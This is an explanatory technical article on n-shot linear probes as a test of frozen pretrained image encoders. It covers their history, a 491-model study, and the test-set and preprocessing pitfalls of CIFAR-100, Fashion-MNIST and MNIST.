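# Few-shot linear probes as a test of pretrained image representations

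## What an n-shot linear probe is and how it came to be used

An n-shot linear probe is a test for pretrained image models. A researcher takes a neural network already trained on a large collection of pictures, keeps its weights fixed, and fits a simple classifier on top of it for a new set of classes, using only n labelled pictures of each class. The network's score is the share of other pictures that the classifier labels correctly. Researchers use these scores to rank pretrained models, sometimes hundreds at once, and to test theories about why some models represent images more usefully than others. They often use three public image collections: CIFAR-100 (small photographs of 100 kinds of object), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

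### The procedure

The pretrained network is the encoder, f. It turns an image x into a list of d numbers, f(x), called the image's features or representation. Many studies take these numbers from the penultimate layer, the last layer before the output that the network learned to produce in pretraining. The value of d depends on the architecture. For ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, d is 2,048 at that layer, and *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) uses this vector for one of its baselines. The Vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, introduced three sizes of it, with d equal to 768, 1,024 and 1,280.

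Freezing the encoder keeps its weights fixed, so it has to process each image only once. The researcher stores the resulting features in a table and uses that table for every later step.

Next, the researcher randomly picks n images from each of the task's k classes. These nk labelled images are the support set, and the classifier is trained on no other labels.

For each class c, the classifier has a list of d weights, w_c, and one offset, b_c. The class's score for an image is w_c · f(x) + b_c, which is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight, plus the offset. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Logistic regression, the usual way to find the weights, converts the k scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. It then picks the weights that make the correct labels of the support set as probable as possible, normally with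 a penalty on large weights. The boundary between any two classes is a flat surface in the d-dimensional space. Because the boundary cannot curve around a class whose images are scattered among those of other classes, accuracy depends heavily on how well the encoder has already separated the classes. The fitting problem is also convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and two laboratories with the same features, support set and penalty should get practically the same classifier.

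The researcher then scores the classifier on the evaluation set, which holds images of the same k classes but none from the support set. Because the score varies with the draw, researchers commonly repeat the whole procedure and average the results. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) repeats its probe five times with different random seeds, while *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) averages 1-shot scores over 50 tasks. The researcher does this for every encoder and ranks the encoders by average accuracy.

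In 1-shot CIFAR-100, k is 100 and n is 1, so the support set has 100 images. A linear classifier on ResNet-50 features has 100 × 2,049 = 204,900 adjustable parameters. A hundred points in a 2,048-dimensional space are almost always linearly independent, and when they are, some linear classifier fits all of them correctly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the support set is therefore not evidence that the features are good. The same holds at 10 shots, with 1,000 images. At 80 shots, the 8,000 images outnumber the dimensions, so a perfect fit is no longer guaranteed.

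The probe's success therefore depends on where the encoder places images outside the support set. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, point out that a single image often contains many visual concepts, so many hypotheses about the label are consistent with it. A photograph labelled "tractor" may also show a field and sky. If the encoder places tractors close together regardless of background, one labelled photograph can be enough for the probe to recognise others. If it groups images mainly by background, a probe fitted on that photograph will mostly pick out images of fields, whether or not they contain tractors.

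### Why freeze the encoder, and why use few labels

The alternative to freezing the encoder is fine-tuning, which adapts its weights to the new task and usually gives higher accuracy. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained the image model CLIP on 400 million pairs of pictures and texts, acknowledged this but chose linear probes, mainly because fine-tuning changes the features for each dataset and can hide failures of pretraining by compensating for them. A linear classifier is too inflexible to compensate for much. They also had to tune 1,782 evaluations, covering 66 models on 27 datasets, and fine-tuning has many more settings to tune.

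Dosovitskiy and colleagues mainly cared about fine-tuned accuracy, but used few-shot linear scores as a quick check when fine-tuning would have taken too much compute. They fitted the probe with regularised least squares to targets of −1 and 1 instead of logistic regression, because the least-squares problem has an exact closed-form solution.

Not everyone accepts linear evaluation as a substitute for fine-tuning. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) compared the two across its set of tasks and found that linear evaluation gave significantly lower accuracy, even with only 1,000 labelled examples. It also changed the gaps between models. Two models pretrained with a tenth of ImageNet's labels trailed a model pretrained with all of them by 1–2% after fine-tuning and by 4–5% under linear evaluation. (ImageNet is the large photograph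 collection on which most image models train; its usual version has 1,000 classes.) This is a serious objection for someone choosing a model to adapt, since the linear score may favour the wrong one. It matters much less to someone who wants to know what pretraining alone put into the features, because for that purpose the score after fine-tuning is misleading.

One reason to test with few labels is practical. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) argue in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that the best representation is the one that lets a predictor be learned most efficiently. Every extra label a task needs makes the representation more expensive to use and means fewer people can use it. An n-shot probe measures how well a linear classifier does with few labels, whereas a full-data probe is fitted on the whole training set. However, each n-shot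 score applies to only one value of n, and Whitney and colleagues show that the order of two representations can reverse as n grows.

Plentiful labels can also shrink the differences a researcher wants to measure. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted probes to the layers of a small, untrained MNIST network. Its random layers cut the test error from 8% to 2%. If an untrained network reaches 98% accuracy with the full set of labels, the last two points leave little room for ranking pretrained ones.

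### How the method came to be used

Researchers were using n-shot linear probes before the method had that name. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) took a convolutional network trained to sort ImageNet's 1,000 classes, froze it, and fitted logistic regressions and linear support vector machines (another kind of linear classifier) on the outputs of its late layers. They did this because labels were scarce, and a large network trained from scratch on a small dataset overfits badly. On Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, they trained on 30 random images per class, tested on the rest and averaged the results over five such splits. Their best classifier reached 86.9% accuracy. With one training image per class they got 33.0%, compared with about 1% for guessing.

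Linear probes gained a second use with self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on images without human labels. Such a network has no class outputs, so its builders need another way to find out what it has learned about objects. *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016) trained a network to add colour to grey photographs, then froze the weights and fitted linear classifiers on each convolutional layer using ImageNet's labels.

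The word "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio, later the same year. They compared their classifiers to thermometers placed throughout a network, because a probe has its own trainable parameters but must not influence the model it measures. In a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, the validation error of their probes was 99% on the raw input and fell almost without interruption to 31% at the last block. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so it cannot contain more information about the image than its input did. Alain and Bengio concluded that deeper layers make the information easier for a simple classifier to use. Their example was a picture of a lion printed as raw computer code, which contains all the information a person needs but in a form they could not use to escape the lion.

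Alain and Bengio used probes to study the layers within single networks, on the classes those networks were trained to recognise. Ranking different networks by probe accuracy became routine through self-supervised learning. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) described linear evaluation as a widely used protocol, with test accuracy as a proxy for the quality of the representation. Most of these probes were trained on all the labelled data, but some comparisons from the same period used few labels. For example, *An empirical study of pretrained representations for few-shot classification* (2019) tested frozen features from several networks with 1 to 20 labelled images per class on 14 datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-100.

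Radford and colleagues combined few-shot evaluation with linear probing in their 2021 work on CLIP. CLIP can classify pictures with no labelled examples by matching each picture to the names of the classes. To find out how many labelled examples per class a linear probe needs to match this zero-shot accuracy, they fitted logistic regressions at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 shots on the features of CLIP and many other public models, using 20 datasets, and plotted accuracy against the number of shots. Zero-shot CLIP matched a 4-shot probe on its own features and roughly matched the best 16-shot probe on any other model in the comparison.

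The method has changed little since. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues call linear probing a standard way to evaluate representations and run more than 144,000 such evaluations on vision and language models. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) tests its encoders on CIFAR-100 with penalised logistic regression on frozen features, and *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) fits its probe on 50 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

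Plain logistic regression also compares rather well with methods designed for small support sets. It beat almost all of them on the benchmark in *RepICL* (2026). However, on the older convolutional networks that researchers used to develop these methods, three of the methods still outperform it on the same frozen features.

### A study of 491 models

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (NeurIPS 2023), Sucholutsky and Griffiths asked whether how closely a model agrees with human judgments of image similarity predicts how well it learns new classes from a few labelled examples. The study is worth following in detail because it runs the basic procedure at scale and uses the scores to support a theoretical claim.

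The 491 models came from PyTorch Image Models (timm), a public library of pretrained networks, and ranged from MobileNets, built to be small, to large Vision Transformers. All were trained on ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, though some were first trained on a larger collection. Sucholutsky and Griffiths took each model's penultimate-layer features and fitted a logistic regression to them with scikit-learn, a standard Python library. They also fitted two small neural-network classifiers, one with a single layer and one with two, and kept the settings of both fixed across all models and datasets.

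They justify the linear probe by citing earlier work, according to which it usually performs about as well as fine-tuning and measures the internal representation more accurately, because fine-tuning distorts that representation. The first claim is doubtful, given how much accuracy models lost on the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark when their pretrained weights were frozen. The second is close to the argument Radford and colleagues made, and is a better reason to use the probe in a study about representations.

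They used six values of n (1, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80) on CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and MNIST. With 491 models, that makes 8,838 combinations of model, dataset and n for the linear probe alone. The experiments ran on one rented Amazon server without graphics processors, which suggests that the method needs little computing power once the encoders exist.

On CIFAR-100, Sucholutsky and Griffiths made the unusual choice of drawing both the support set and the evaluation set from the test images. Radford and colleagues fit their full-data probes on a dataset's training images and report accuracy on its test images. CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, 100 per class. Sucholutsky and Griffiths put n images per class in the support set and evaluated on the rest. The split is legitimate because the two sets never overlap, but a larger support set leaves fewer images for evaluation. At 1 shot, the probe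 is trained on 100 images and evaluated on 9,900. At 80 shots, it is trained on 8,000 and evaluated on 2,000, or 20 per class. For a single draw at a given accuracy, the sampling error from the evaluation images is more than twice as large at 80 shots as at 1 shot.

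## Choosing the test images and checking what the models have seen

If the test images are too easy, every encoder gets about the same n-shot score. If an encoder's training data included the test images, or images picked to resemble them, the score partly reflects that exposure. CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and MNIST are free, small and quick to run, but each has problems of this kind.

### The three datasets and their distance from ImageNet

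| | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size in pixels | 32 × 32 | 28 × 28 | 28 × 28 |
| Colour | colour | greyscale | greyscale |
| Classes | 100 kinds of object, animal and scene | 10 kinds of clothing, shoe and bag | 10 digits |
| Training images per class | 500 | 6,000 | about 6,000 |
| Test images per class | 100 | 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Origin | image search engines | an online shop's product photographs | handwriting |

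The CIFAR-100 pictures come from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million images. According to *Do we train on test data?* (Barz and Denzler, 2019), the makers of Tiny Images queried search engines for roughly 75,000 terms from the WordNet dictionary and shrank every result to 32 × 32 pixels. CIFAR-100 has slightly looser standards for which images to include than the ten-class CIFAR-10. It includes some line drawings and cartoons, and some pictures with several objects of the labelled kind.

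Fashion-MNIST uses MNIST's format with harder images, so that researchers can switch by changing one download address. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) made it from front-view thumbnails of 70,000 products sold by the retailer Zalando. They trimmed the borders, shrank the longer side to 28 pixels by skipping rows and columns, sharpened the images, padded them to a square, inverted the brightness and removed the colour. They left out white products, which barely stood out from the pale background. The labels are silhouette codes that Zalando's fashion experts had already assigned, one per product.

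Images from CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and MNIST don't look much like the ones an ImageNet encoder trained on. Many of these encoders take inputs of 224 × 224 pixels, so a CIFAR-100 picture has to be enlarged sevenfold in each direction, but it still shows an everyday object in colour, often in its surroundings. Fashion-MNIST shows everyday objects without colour or surroundings, and MNIST shows no objects. Sucholutsky and Griffiths rank CIFAR-100 closest to the photographs in their study, followed by Fashion-MNIST and then MNIST.

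Earlier tests fit this order. *An empirical study of pretrained representations for few-shot classification* found that networks trained on ImageNet's labels did well on enlarged CIFAR images and poorly on MNIST. The ranking of the encoders also changed with the dataset. Networks trained to withstand small malicious changes to their input did better than their ordinary counterparts on MNIST and other unfamiliar images, but slightly worse on natural photographs.

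A low score doesn't prove that the images are far from the pretraining data, because difficulty and distance from ImageNet don't always go together. Odonnat and colleagues define a dataset's transfer difficulty as the average error of a standard linear probe across their 15 models. On this measure, CIFAR-100 is the seventh easiest of 18 datasets, and satellite images, which look nothing like ImageNet, are the second easiest. Photographs of aircraft look a lot like ImageNet but are harder than clip art and paintings, probably because the classes are aircraft models that differ in small details.

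### What ImageNet accuracy predicts

Sucholutsky and Griffiths report the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and 1-shot accuracy across their 491 models. It was 0.68 for CIFAR, 0.10 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.07 for MNIST, compared with 0.81 to 0.86 for three altered versions of ImageNet.

The appendix labels the first figure, 0.68, "CIFAR10", but the main text describes few-shot tests only on CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, and no experiment on CIFAR-10. The label is most likely a mistake, and 0.68 most likely belongs to CIFAR-100, though only the full results could confirm this.

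Based on squared correlations, a straight-line relation with ImageNet accuracy accounts for about 46% of the variation in 1-shot scores on CIFAR, 1% on Fashion-MNIST and 0.5% on MNIST. If the 491 models were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would be about −0.02 to 0.16 on MNIST, which includes zero, and 0.01 to 0.19 on Fashion-MNIST, which barely excludes it. Many of the models are variants of one another, so the real intervals are wider.

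A near-zero correlation may mean that the features that make an encoder good at sorting ImageNet photographs don't help it tell a 4 from a 9. It could also arise because nearly all the encoders score within a narrow band, which leaves little variation to predict. And a correlation of this kind measures only straight-line relations, so it would miss one in which the middling ImageNet models did worst on digits.

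Noise in the scores also lowers correlations. A 1-shot MNIST probe learns from ten images, and a different ten would give a different score. The expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the share of variation in scores that reflects stable differences between encoders. If that share were a quarter, a true correlation of 0.14 would show up as 0.07. But noise alone can't plausibly explain the gap between MNIST and CIFAR, because a true 0.68 would shrink to 0.07 only if about 99% of the variation in MNIST scores were noise. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also found that a measure based on representational alignment significantly predicted few-shot scores on MNIST, though more weakly than on CIFAR-100, which would be unlikely if the scores were almost pure noise.

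Pretraining could still help with digits even if the correlation is near zero. The correlation depends on how the encoders are ordered, not on how accurate they are overall, so all 491 could beat a classifier on raw pixels by a wide margin and still show no correlation with ImageNet accuracy. Every encoder in this set was also trained on ImageNet-1k, and adding encoders that learned from captions or unlabelled web images could raise or lower the correlation.

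Whichever explanation is right, ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide for choosing an encoder for scans, diagrams or handwriting, and a few-shot test on the images in question takes little effort.

### Floors and ceilings

Interpreting an accuracy requires knowing what a trivial method would score. Random guessing gives 1% on CIFAR-100 and 10% on the other two. A better baseline is the same linear classifier fitted directly to the pixels, which is equivalent to using an encoder that returns its input unchanged.

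Xiao and colleagues ran this test on both greyscale datasets, using all 60,000 training images. Their best logistic regression on raw pixels reached 84.2% on Fashion-MNIST and between 91% and 92% on MNIST. Classifiers that can draw curved boundaries did better on the same pixels. A support vector machine reached 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 97.8% on MNIST. The best specialised networks of the time exceeded 99.7% on MNIST.

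A full-data probe that scores 90% on MNIST does worse than a linear classifier trained on raw pixels. Strong models can also fall below this baseline. CLIP got 88% on MNIST without any labelled digits, and its developers pointed out that logistic regression on raw pixels beats it. The comparison is uneven, since the pixel classifier learned from 60,000 labelled digits, but it shows how high the baseline is on MNIST. The baseline is far lower for photographs, as Alain and Bengio's probe on raw ImageNet images showed.

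These pixel figures are too high to serve as a baseline for a few-shot test, because they come from classifiers trained on thousands of labels per class. The right comparison for a 1-shot probe is a 1-shot classifier on raw pixels, fitted on the same draws as the probes. This takes minutes without a graphics processor. An untrained copy of the encoder's architecture is a useful second baseline, because Alain and Bengio found that random layers alone can make digits easier to classify. Without both baselines, readers can't tell how much of a 1-shot MNIST score comes from pretraining.

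At the other end, scores bunch together as they approach the best possible. Odonnat and colleagues fitted full-data probes on CIFAR-100 for four families of Vision Transformer, all with 307 million parameters:

| Encoder | How it learned | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | from human labels | 82.8% |
| AIMv2 | by predicting its input piece by piece | 88.9% |
| DINOv2 | without labels, by matching different views of an image | 91.4% |
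| DINOv3 | as DINOv2, on more data | 92.0% |

The probes use the final layer. Choosing a better layer and module would add between 0.1 points (DINOv3) and 2.9 points (ViT).

Supervised ViT clearly trails, by 6 points or more. The gap between DINOv2 and DINOv3 is less clear, at 0.6 points, or 60 of the 10,000 test images. On the easier CIFAR-10, the same two models score 99.0% and 98.8%, in the opposite order. On the aircraft photographs, where scores still have room to improve, DINOv3 leads DINOv2 by 8.6 points.

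Bigger models come even closer to the highest CIFAR-100 score the labels allow, which is about 96%, as the next part shows. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports full-data scores of 96.0% for its 7-billion-parameter encoder, 95.0% for AM-RADIOv2.5 (a model that merges several others) and 92.7% for SigLIP, which learned from captioned images.

Few-shot probes leave more room for scores to differ, so two encoders that tie at 92% with all the labels can still have different 1-shot accuracy, which the full-data scores wouldn't show.

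### Duplicates, wrong labels and a withdrawn source

CIFAR-100 contains many duplicate images. Barz and Denzler trained a small network on the training images, used its features to find the nearest training image for each test image, and inspected the pairs by hand, closest first, until 20 in a row were plainly different. They counted a pair as duplicates if one image was an exact copy of the other, a copy with changed colours or cropping, or so similar that the difference takes a second glance to see. They found 891 test images with a duplicate in the training set and another 104 duplicates within the test set, together about 10% of the test images. Cockroaches, oranges and lawn mowers were the worst affected classes.

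Networks trained on the whole CIFAR-100 training set score better because some test images have duplicates in it. ResNet-110, for example, misclassified 26.1% of the full test set but only 2.9% of the test images with a duplicate in the training set. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images to make the ciFAIR-100 test set, the error of six architectures rose by an average of 2.73 percentage points, but their ranking did not change.

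Far fewer of these pairs affect a few-shot probe, because a duplicate helps only when its twin is in the support set. If the support set comes from the training images and each affected test image has one twin there, the expected number of test images with a twin in the support set at n shots is 891 × n/500, or about 2 of 10,000 at 1 shot and 143 at 80 shots.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths drew both the support and evaluation sets from the test images, so the relevant count is the 104 duplicates within those images. If these form 104 separate pairs within classes, about 2 of the 9,900 evaluation images would have a duplicate in the support set at 1 shot, and about 34 of 2,000 (1.7%) would at 80 shots. The effect on a ranking should be small, because the probe would classify many of those images correctly anyway and every encoder is tested on the same pairs. But the effect grows with the number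 of shots, which complicates comparing scores across shots. Finding and removing close pairs between the support and evaluation sets would show whether they change the scores.

Wrong labels are a bigger problem at 1 shot. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a network's predictions to flag test images whose labels looked wrong, then showed each flagged image to five paid workers. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. They flagged 2,235 of CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images and confirmed 585 errors (5.85%). The error rate was 0.15% (15 images) for MNIST and 5.83% for ImageNet's validation set. They did not examine Fashion-MNIST.

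For 318 of the 585 images, most workers preferred the different label that the method had proposed, and for 37 most rejected both labels. For 20 most saw both classes, and for 210 no answer got a majority. So about 355 labels, or 3.6%, are wrong by majority vote, and the rest are disputable. Since workers checked only the flagged images, the true number of wrong labels may be higher.

This roughly limits the accuracy a model can reach. An encoder that agreed with the workers on every image would score between 94% and about 96.5%, depending on how many of the disputed labels it matched. The largest DINOv3 model scored 96.0%, which is above the 94.15% of labels that nobody successfully challenged, so it must have matched at least 185 of the disputed labels. Some of those labels may be correct. A probe fitted on 50,000 training labels may also learn the labellers' habits, including their consistent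 mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues found this pattern on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones and did worse on those images once the labels were corrected. Correcting the labels did not change the overall ranking of models on either benchmark, but it would have if mislabelled images had been somewhat more common. On ImageNet, the small ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6%.

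In a 1-shot test, label errors also get into the support set. If the support set comes from the CIFAR-100 test images, on average about six of the 100 classes will have a disputed label on their only example. The probe may then learn the wrong thing for those classes and may misclassify most of their evaluation images. By 80 shots, each class has enough correctly labeled examples to outweigh the bad ones. Northcutt and colleagues published corrected test sets, so a researcher can run the probe on the original and corrected versions and compare the rankings.

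Label errors also affect the ImageNet accuracies used in the correlations. Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested their models on ImageNet's original labels and on a relabelled version. All the models scored higher on the new labels, but the gain varied with the model's representational alignment.

In 2020 the creators of Tiny Images, the source of the CIFAR pictures, took it offline and asked researchers to delete their copies, after Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu showed that it contained offensive pictures and had slurs among its category names. CIFAR-100 is still in general use. Barz and Denzler drew replacement pictures from Tiny Images for ciFAIR in 2019, but researchers can no longer properly do this. New test images for the 100 classes would have to come from another source, and would differ in ways that are hard to separate from the effect being tested.

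### What the encoder has already seen

A few-shot test should use classes that are new to the encoder, but many CIFAR-100 classes are not new to a model pretrained on ImageNet. To avoid this kind of overlap, *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) removed 389 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes before pretraining because they were similar or identical to classes in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet. The count for CIFAR-100 alone would be lower, since Tiny-ImageNet is a selection of 200 ImageNet classes and probably accounts for at least half of the 389.

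An encoder trained on ImageNet's labels has seen about 1,300 labelled photographs of each ImageNet class, so one more picture at test time mainly lets the probe match the new label to a group the encoder already recognises. This may partly explain why ImageNet accuracy predicts 1-shot CIFAR scores as well as it does, since the two tests require some of the same distinctions. All 491 models in Sucholutsky and Griffiths's study have this advantage, so it is less of a problem for their ranking than for one that mixes encoders trained on ImageNet labels with encoders that never saw them. Training on the labels doesn't guarantee first place, though, since the supervised ViT came last among the four.

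The check is to split the 100 classes into those with a close ImageNet counterpart and those without, run the probe on each group separately, and see whether the encoders rank in the same order. The list of 389 classes is of limited help because it is not public. *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025) includes a similar check, but the list had to be requested first. A researcher can draw up a new list from the class names in an afternoon, and should publish it. Fashion-MNIST needs the same check, because ImageNet has classes for sandals, running shoes and several kinds of clothing. MNIST doesn't, because ImageNet has no classes for digits.

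The encoder may also have seen the test images themselves, since models such as CLIP learn from web images and benchmark images circulate on the web. The CLIP team ran a duplicate detector on each of 35 evaluation datasets, tuning its threshold by hand. They compared the model's accuracy on the whole dataset with its accuracy on the images that had no match in the training data. The median overlap was 2.2%, and they found none for MNIST. Including the overlapping images rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points and raised it by at most 0.6 points.

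For CIFAR-100, *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) cites the analysis as evidence of a 5% overlap that raises CLIP's accuracy. The 5% figure is doubtful because the CLIP team noticed that many of the matches were false positives, in which different birds or planes looked the same at low resolution. The matched images may also be easier than the rest, which would look like a benefit from training on them.

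Other teams remove overlapping images before training. *DataComp* (2023), a public collection of image–text pairs, used a copy-detection model to remove web images that matched any of its evaluation sets, and flagged about 2.8% of the downloaded images. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) removed fewer than 50,000 overlapping images from the collection of 300 million used to train its largest model. It also removed near-duplicates from the test sets after training and scored the models again, and the results barely changed.

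There is only weak evidence that leaked test images distort accuracy much, at least for large training collections. How well duplicate detectors work on tiny images remains uncertain. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) describes a check designed for 32-pixel images. It removes anything within a small pixel-by-pixel distance of a test image, then applies two measures of visual similarity to the next closest candidates. By this standard, Tiny Images contained about 60,000 duplicates of CIFAR-100 test images. Another group's looser definition gave nearly 14 million duplicates of a set of 10,000 CIFAR test images, so a reported overlap rate for CIFAR means little without the threshold used to calculate it.

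Fashion-MNIST is hard to check for overlap with an encoder's training data. Its images were made from product photographs on a public shopping site, so a training set of web images may include the full-size colour versions, possibly with captions naming the garments. A duplicate detector would have trouble matching those photographs to inverted grey thumbnails 28 pixels high.

If the encoder's training data is public, researchers can search it for the test images, using a stated threshold for what counts as a match, and report accuracy with and without the matches. If the data is not public, the best substitute is a test set of images created after the encoder's builders collected their data.

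The least visible kind of exposure comes from curation. For *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) started with 1.3 billion web images and removed duplicates, along with anything too similar to the training or test images of their evaluation datasets, which left 744 million. From these they picked images that resembled established benchmark collections. For each picture in a large collection, they took the nearest web images. For a small collection, they sorted the web images into 100,000 clusters and drew from every cluster that contained more than three of the collection's pictures. They also added some collections whole, which brought the training set to 142 million images. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) describes this set as "closely aligned with downstream classic vision evaluation tasks".

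DINOv2 probably never saw a copy of a test image, but for many benchmarks it trained on a million or more pictures that resemble the benchmark's own. A probe score on one of those benchmarks will overstate DINOv2's quality relative to an encoder trained on uncurated web images.

It is unclear whether this applies to CIFAR-100, because Oquab and colleagues give two lists that disagree. One marks CIFAR-100 as a dataset they used to retrieve training images. The other, which breaks down the 142 million training images by source, has no entry for it. The entries in the second list add up exactly to the stated total of 142,109,386, so the mark in the first list is probably a mistake. Even so, CIFAR-100 isn't a neutral test. By the second list, nearly four fifths of the training set is ImageNet-22k (the full collection, with about 22,000 classes) or web images retrieved because they resemble ImageNet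 pictures, and such a collection will cover most CIFAR-100 classes well. The scores can't show how much of DINOv2's 2.5-point lead over AIMv2 on CIFAR-100 comes from this.

The first check for curation is to look for the names of the test sets in the encoder's data lists. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST appear in neither of DINOv2's lists, which partly offsets their distance from photographs. The next check is to add a dataset that the curators deliberately kept out. For DINOv2, these include the iNaturalist collections of plant and animal photographs and Places-205, a set of scenes. If an encoder leads on CIFAR-100 but not on the held-out sets, curation is a likely reason. A cleaner test, which takes much more compute, is to train the same architecture with the same method on less selected images. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* did this for the DINO method, with up to 7 billion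 parameters and two billion images from general web crawls.

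## Turning images into features

Before an encoder can process an image from CIFAR-100 or MNIST, the researcher has to change the image's size, pixel values and sometimes number of colour channels. The researcher then chooses which of the encoder's internal outputs to use as features and how to reduce them to one list of numbers per image. Research groups differ on all of these choices, and the last two can change a score by several points.

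### Enlarging and recolouring small images

ResNet-50 shrinks its input 32-fold in each direction, so a 224-pixel photograph ends up as a 7 × 7 grid and a 32-pixel CIFAR image as a single cell. People who train ResNets on CIFAR avoid this by changing the network. The versions that Uselis and Oh (2025) used in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization* skip the initial pooling step and shrink the image less. A researcher with a frozen encoder can't change the network, and enlarges the image instead. Enlarging adds no detail because the software interpolates the new pixels from the old ones, so the encoder gets a very blurry image.

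Vision Transformers also differ in how finely they cut up the enlarged image. At an input size of 224 pixels:

| Patch width | Patches per image | Width in original CIFAR-100 pixels | Width in original MNIST or Fashion-MNIST pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 pixels | 256 | 2.0 | 1.75 |
| 16 pixels | 196 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 32 pixels | 49 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Each patch covers about 21 original CIFAR pixels in an encoder with 32-pixel patches, but only four in one with 14-pixel patches. Developers often choose larger patches to reduce computation, so a probe score reflects both patch size and the quality of the pretraining.

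Using the same input size for every encoder doesn't make the comparison even. Odonnat and colleagues feed 224-pixel images to all 15 of their models and describe this as the models' native resolution, but they also report that DINOv3 was trained on large crops of 256 pixels and small ones of 112. DINOv3 gets 196 patches from a 224-pixel image, compared with 256 from a large training crop. Using the size each encoder was built for can give some encoders many more patches than others. A model built for 384-pixel images with 16-pixel patches would get 576 patches, nearly three times as many as it would get from a 224-pixel image.

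A researcher can measure how resolution affects a CIFAR score by running the same encoder at two input sizes and fitting a probe on the same images each time, which takes one extra pass through the dataset. Comparing different encoders doesn't isolate the effect. On CIFAR-100, DINOv2 (14-pixel patches) beats DINOv3 (16-pixel patches) by 0.4 points at 22 million parameters and 0.7 points at 86 million, but trails at 307 million. Finer patches may have helped the smaller DINOv2 models, but the gaps are small and the two families also differ in data and training method.

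Cropping is easier to get wrong. Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, resize images to 256 pixels and keep the central 224, a common practice for photographs. On a CIFAR-100 picture, this cuts off two original pixels on every side, or 23% of the area. It would be worse on Fashion-MNIST, where each product's longer side fills the frame. The crop would remove an eighth of that length, cutting into the toe and heel of a shoe, for example. Odonnat and colleagues resize straight to 224 pixels, which keeps all of a square image.

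Fashion-MNIST and MNIST images have one grey channel and most encoders expect three colour channels, so the usual fix is to copy the grey values into all three. The first layer of these encoders is linear, so copying has the same effect as summing each filter's weights across the colours. Filters that detect contrast between colours have weights that sum to roughly zero, so they produce almost no output and part of the first layer goes unused.

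The last step is to subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation. For pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the ImageNet means are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406, and the standard deviations are about 0.23. These values centre a typical photograph near zero. A black pixel becomes about −2.1 in red, −2.0 in green and −1.8 in blue, so the background of every digit and garment is far from zero and slightly tinted. Odonnat and colleagues apply the ImageNet values to all their models, while Ciernik and colleagues use the values from each model's own pretraining. The second practice is safer because it doesn't put an encoder trained with other values at a disadvantage.

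### Why the last layer can lose what a new task needs

Most studies take features from the penultimate layer. Alain and Bengio found that probes improved with depth, but they tested each network on the classes it was trained on. Networks trained on ImageNet learn to tell 1,000 kinds of object apart, which seldom depends on the exact angle of a stroke. The later layers can therefore drop that information, even though a digit classifier needs it.

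Uselis and Oh link this to two known effects. In *neural collapse*, the last layer of a classifier maps all images of one class to nearly the same point, which erases differences within the class. In the *tunnel effect*, later layers compress representations that earlier layers had already made linearly separable, which hurts accuracy on unfamiliar images.

Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022), in *Head2Toe*, argue that fine-tuning works largely because it brings such lost information back. If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, a first-order approximation of the new output is

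F(x; w*) ≈ F(x; w) + Σᵢ hᵢ(x) cᵢ(x)

Here w and w* are the weights before and after fine-tuning, hᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i on image x, and cᵢ(x) is the sum of the weight changes, each multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. The sum over i covers the neurons in every layer. If cᵢ(x) varies little between images, fine-tuning is close to fitting a linear probe on all the activations.

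Head2Toe pools the activations of every layer, which can still leave over a million features, and fits a linear classifier with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero. It then keeps the most useful fraction of the features and fits a new linear classifier on those. On the 19 tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, with 1,000 training images per task, it matched fine-tuning on average with 0.6% of the training computation, and it beat fine-tuning on the tasks least like ImageNet.

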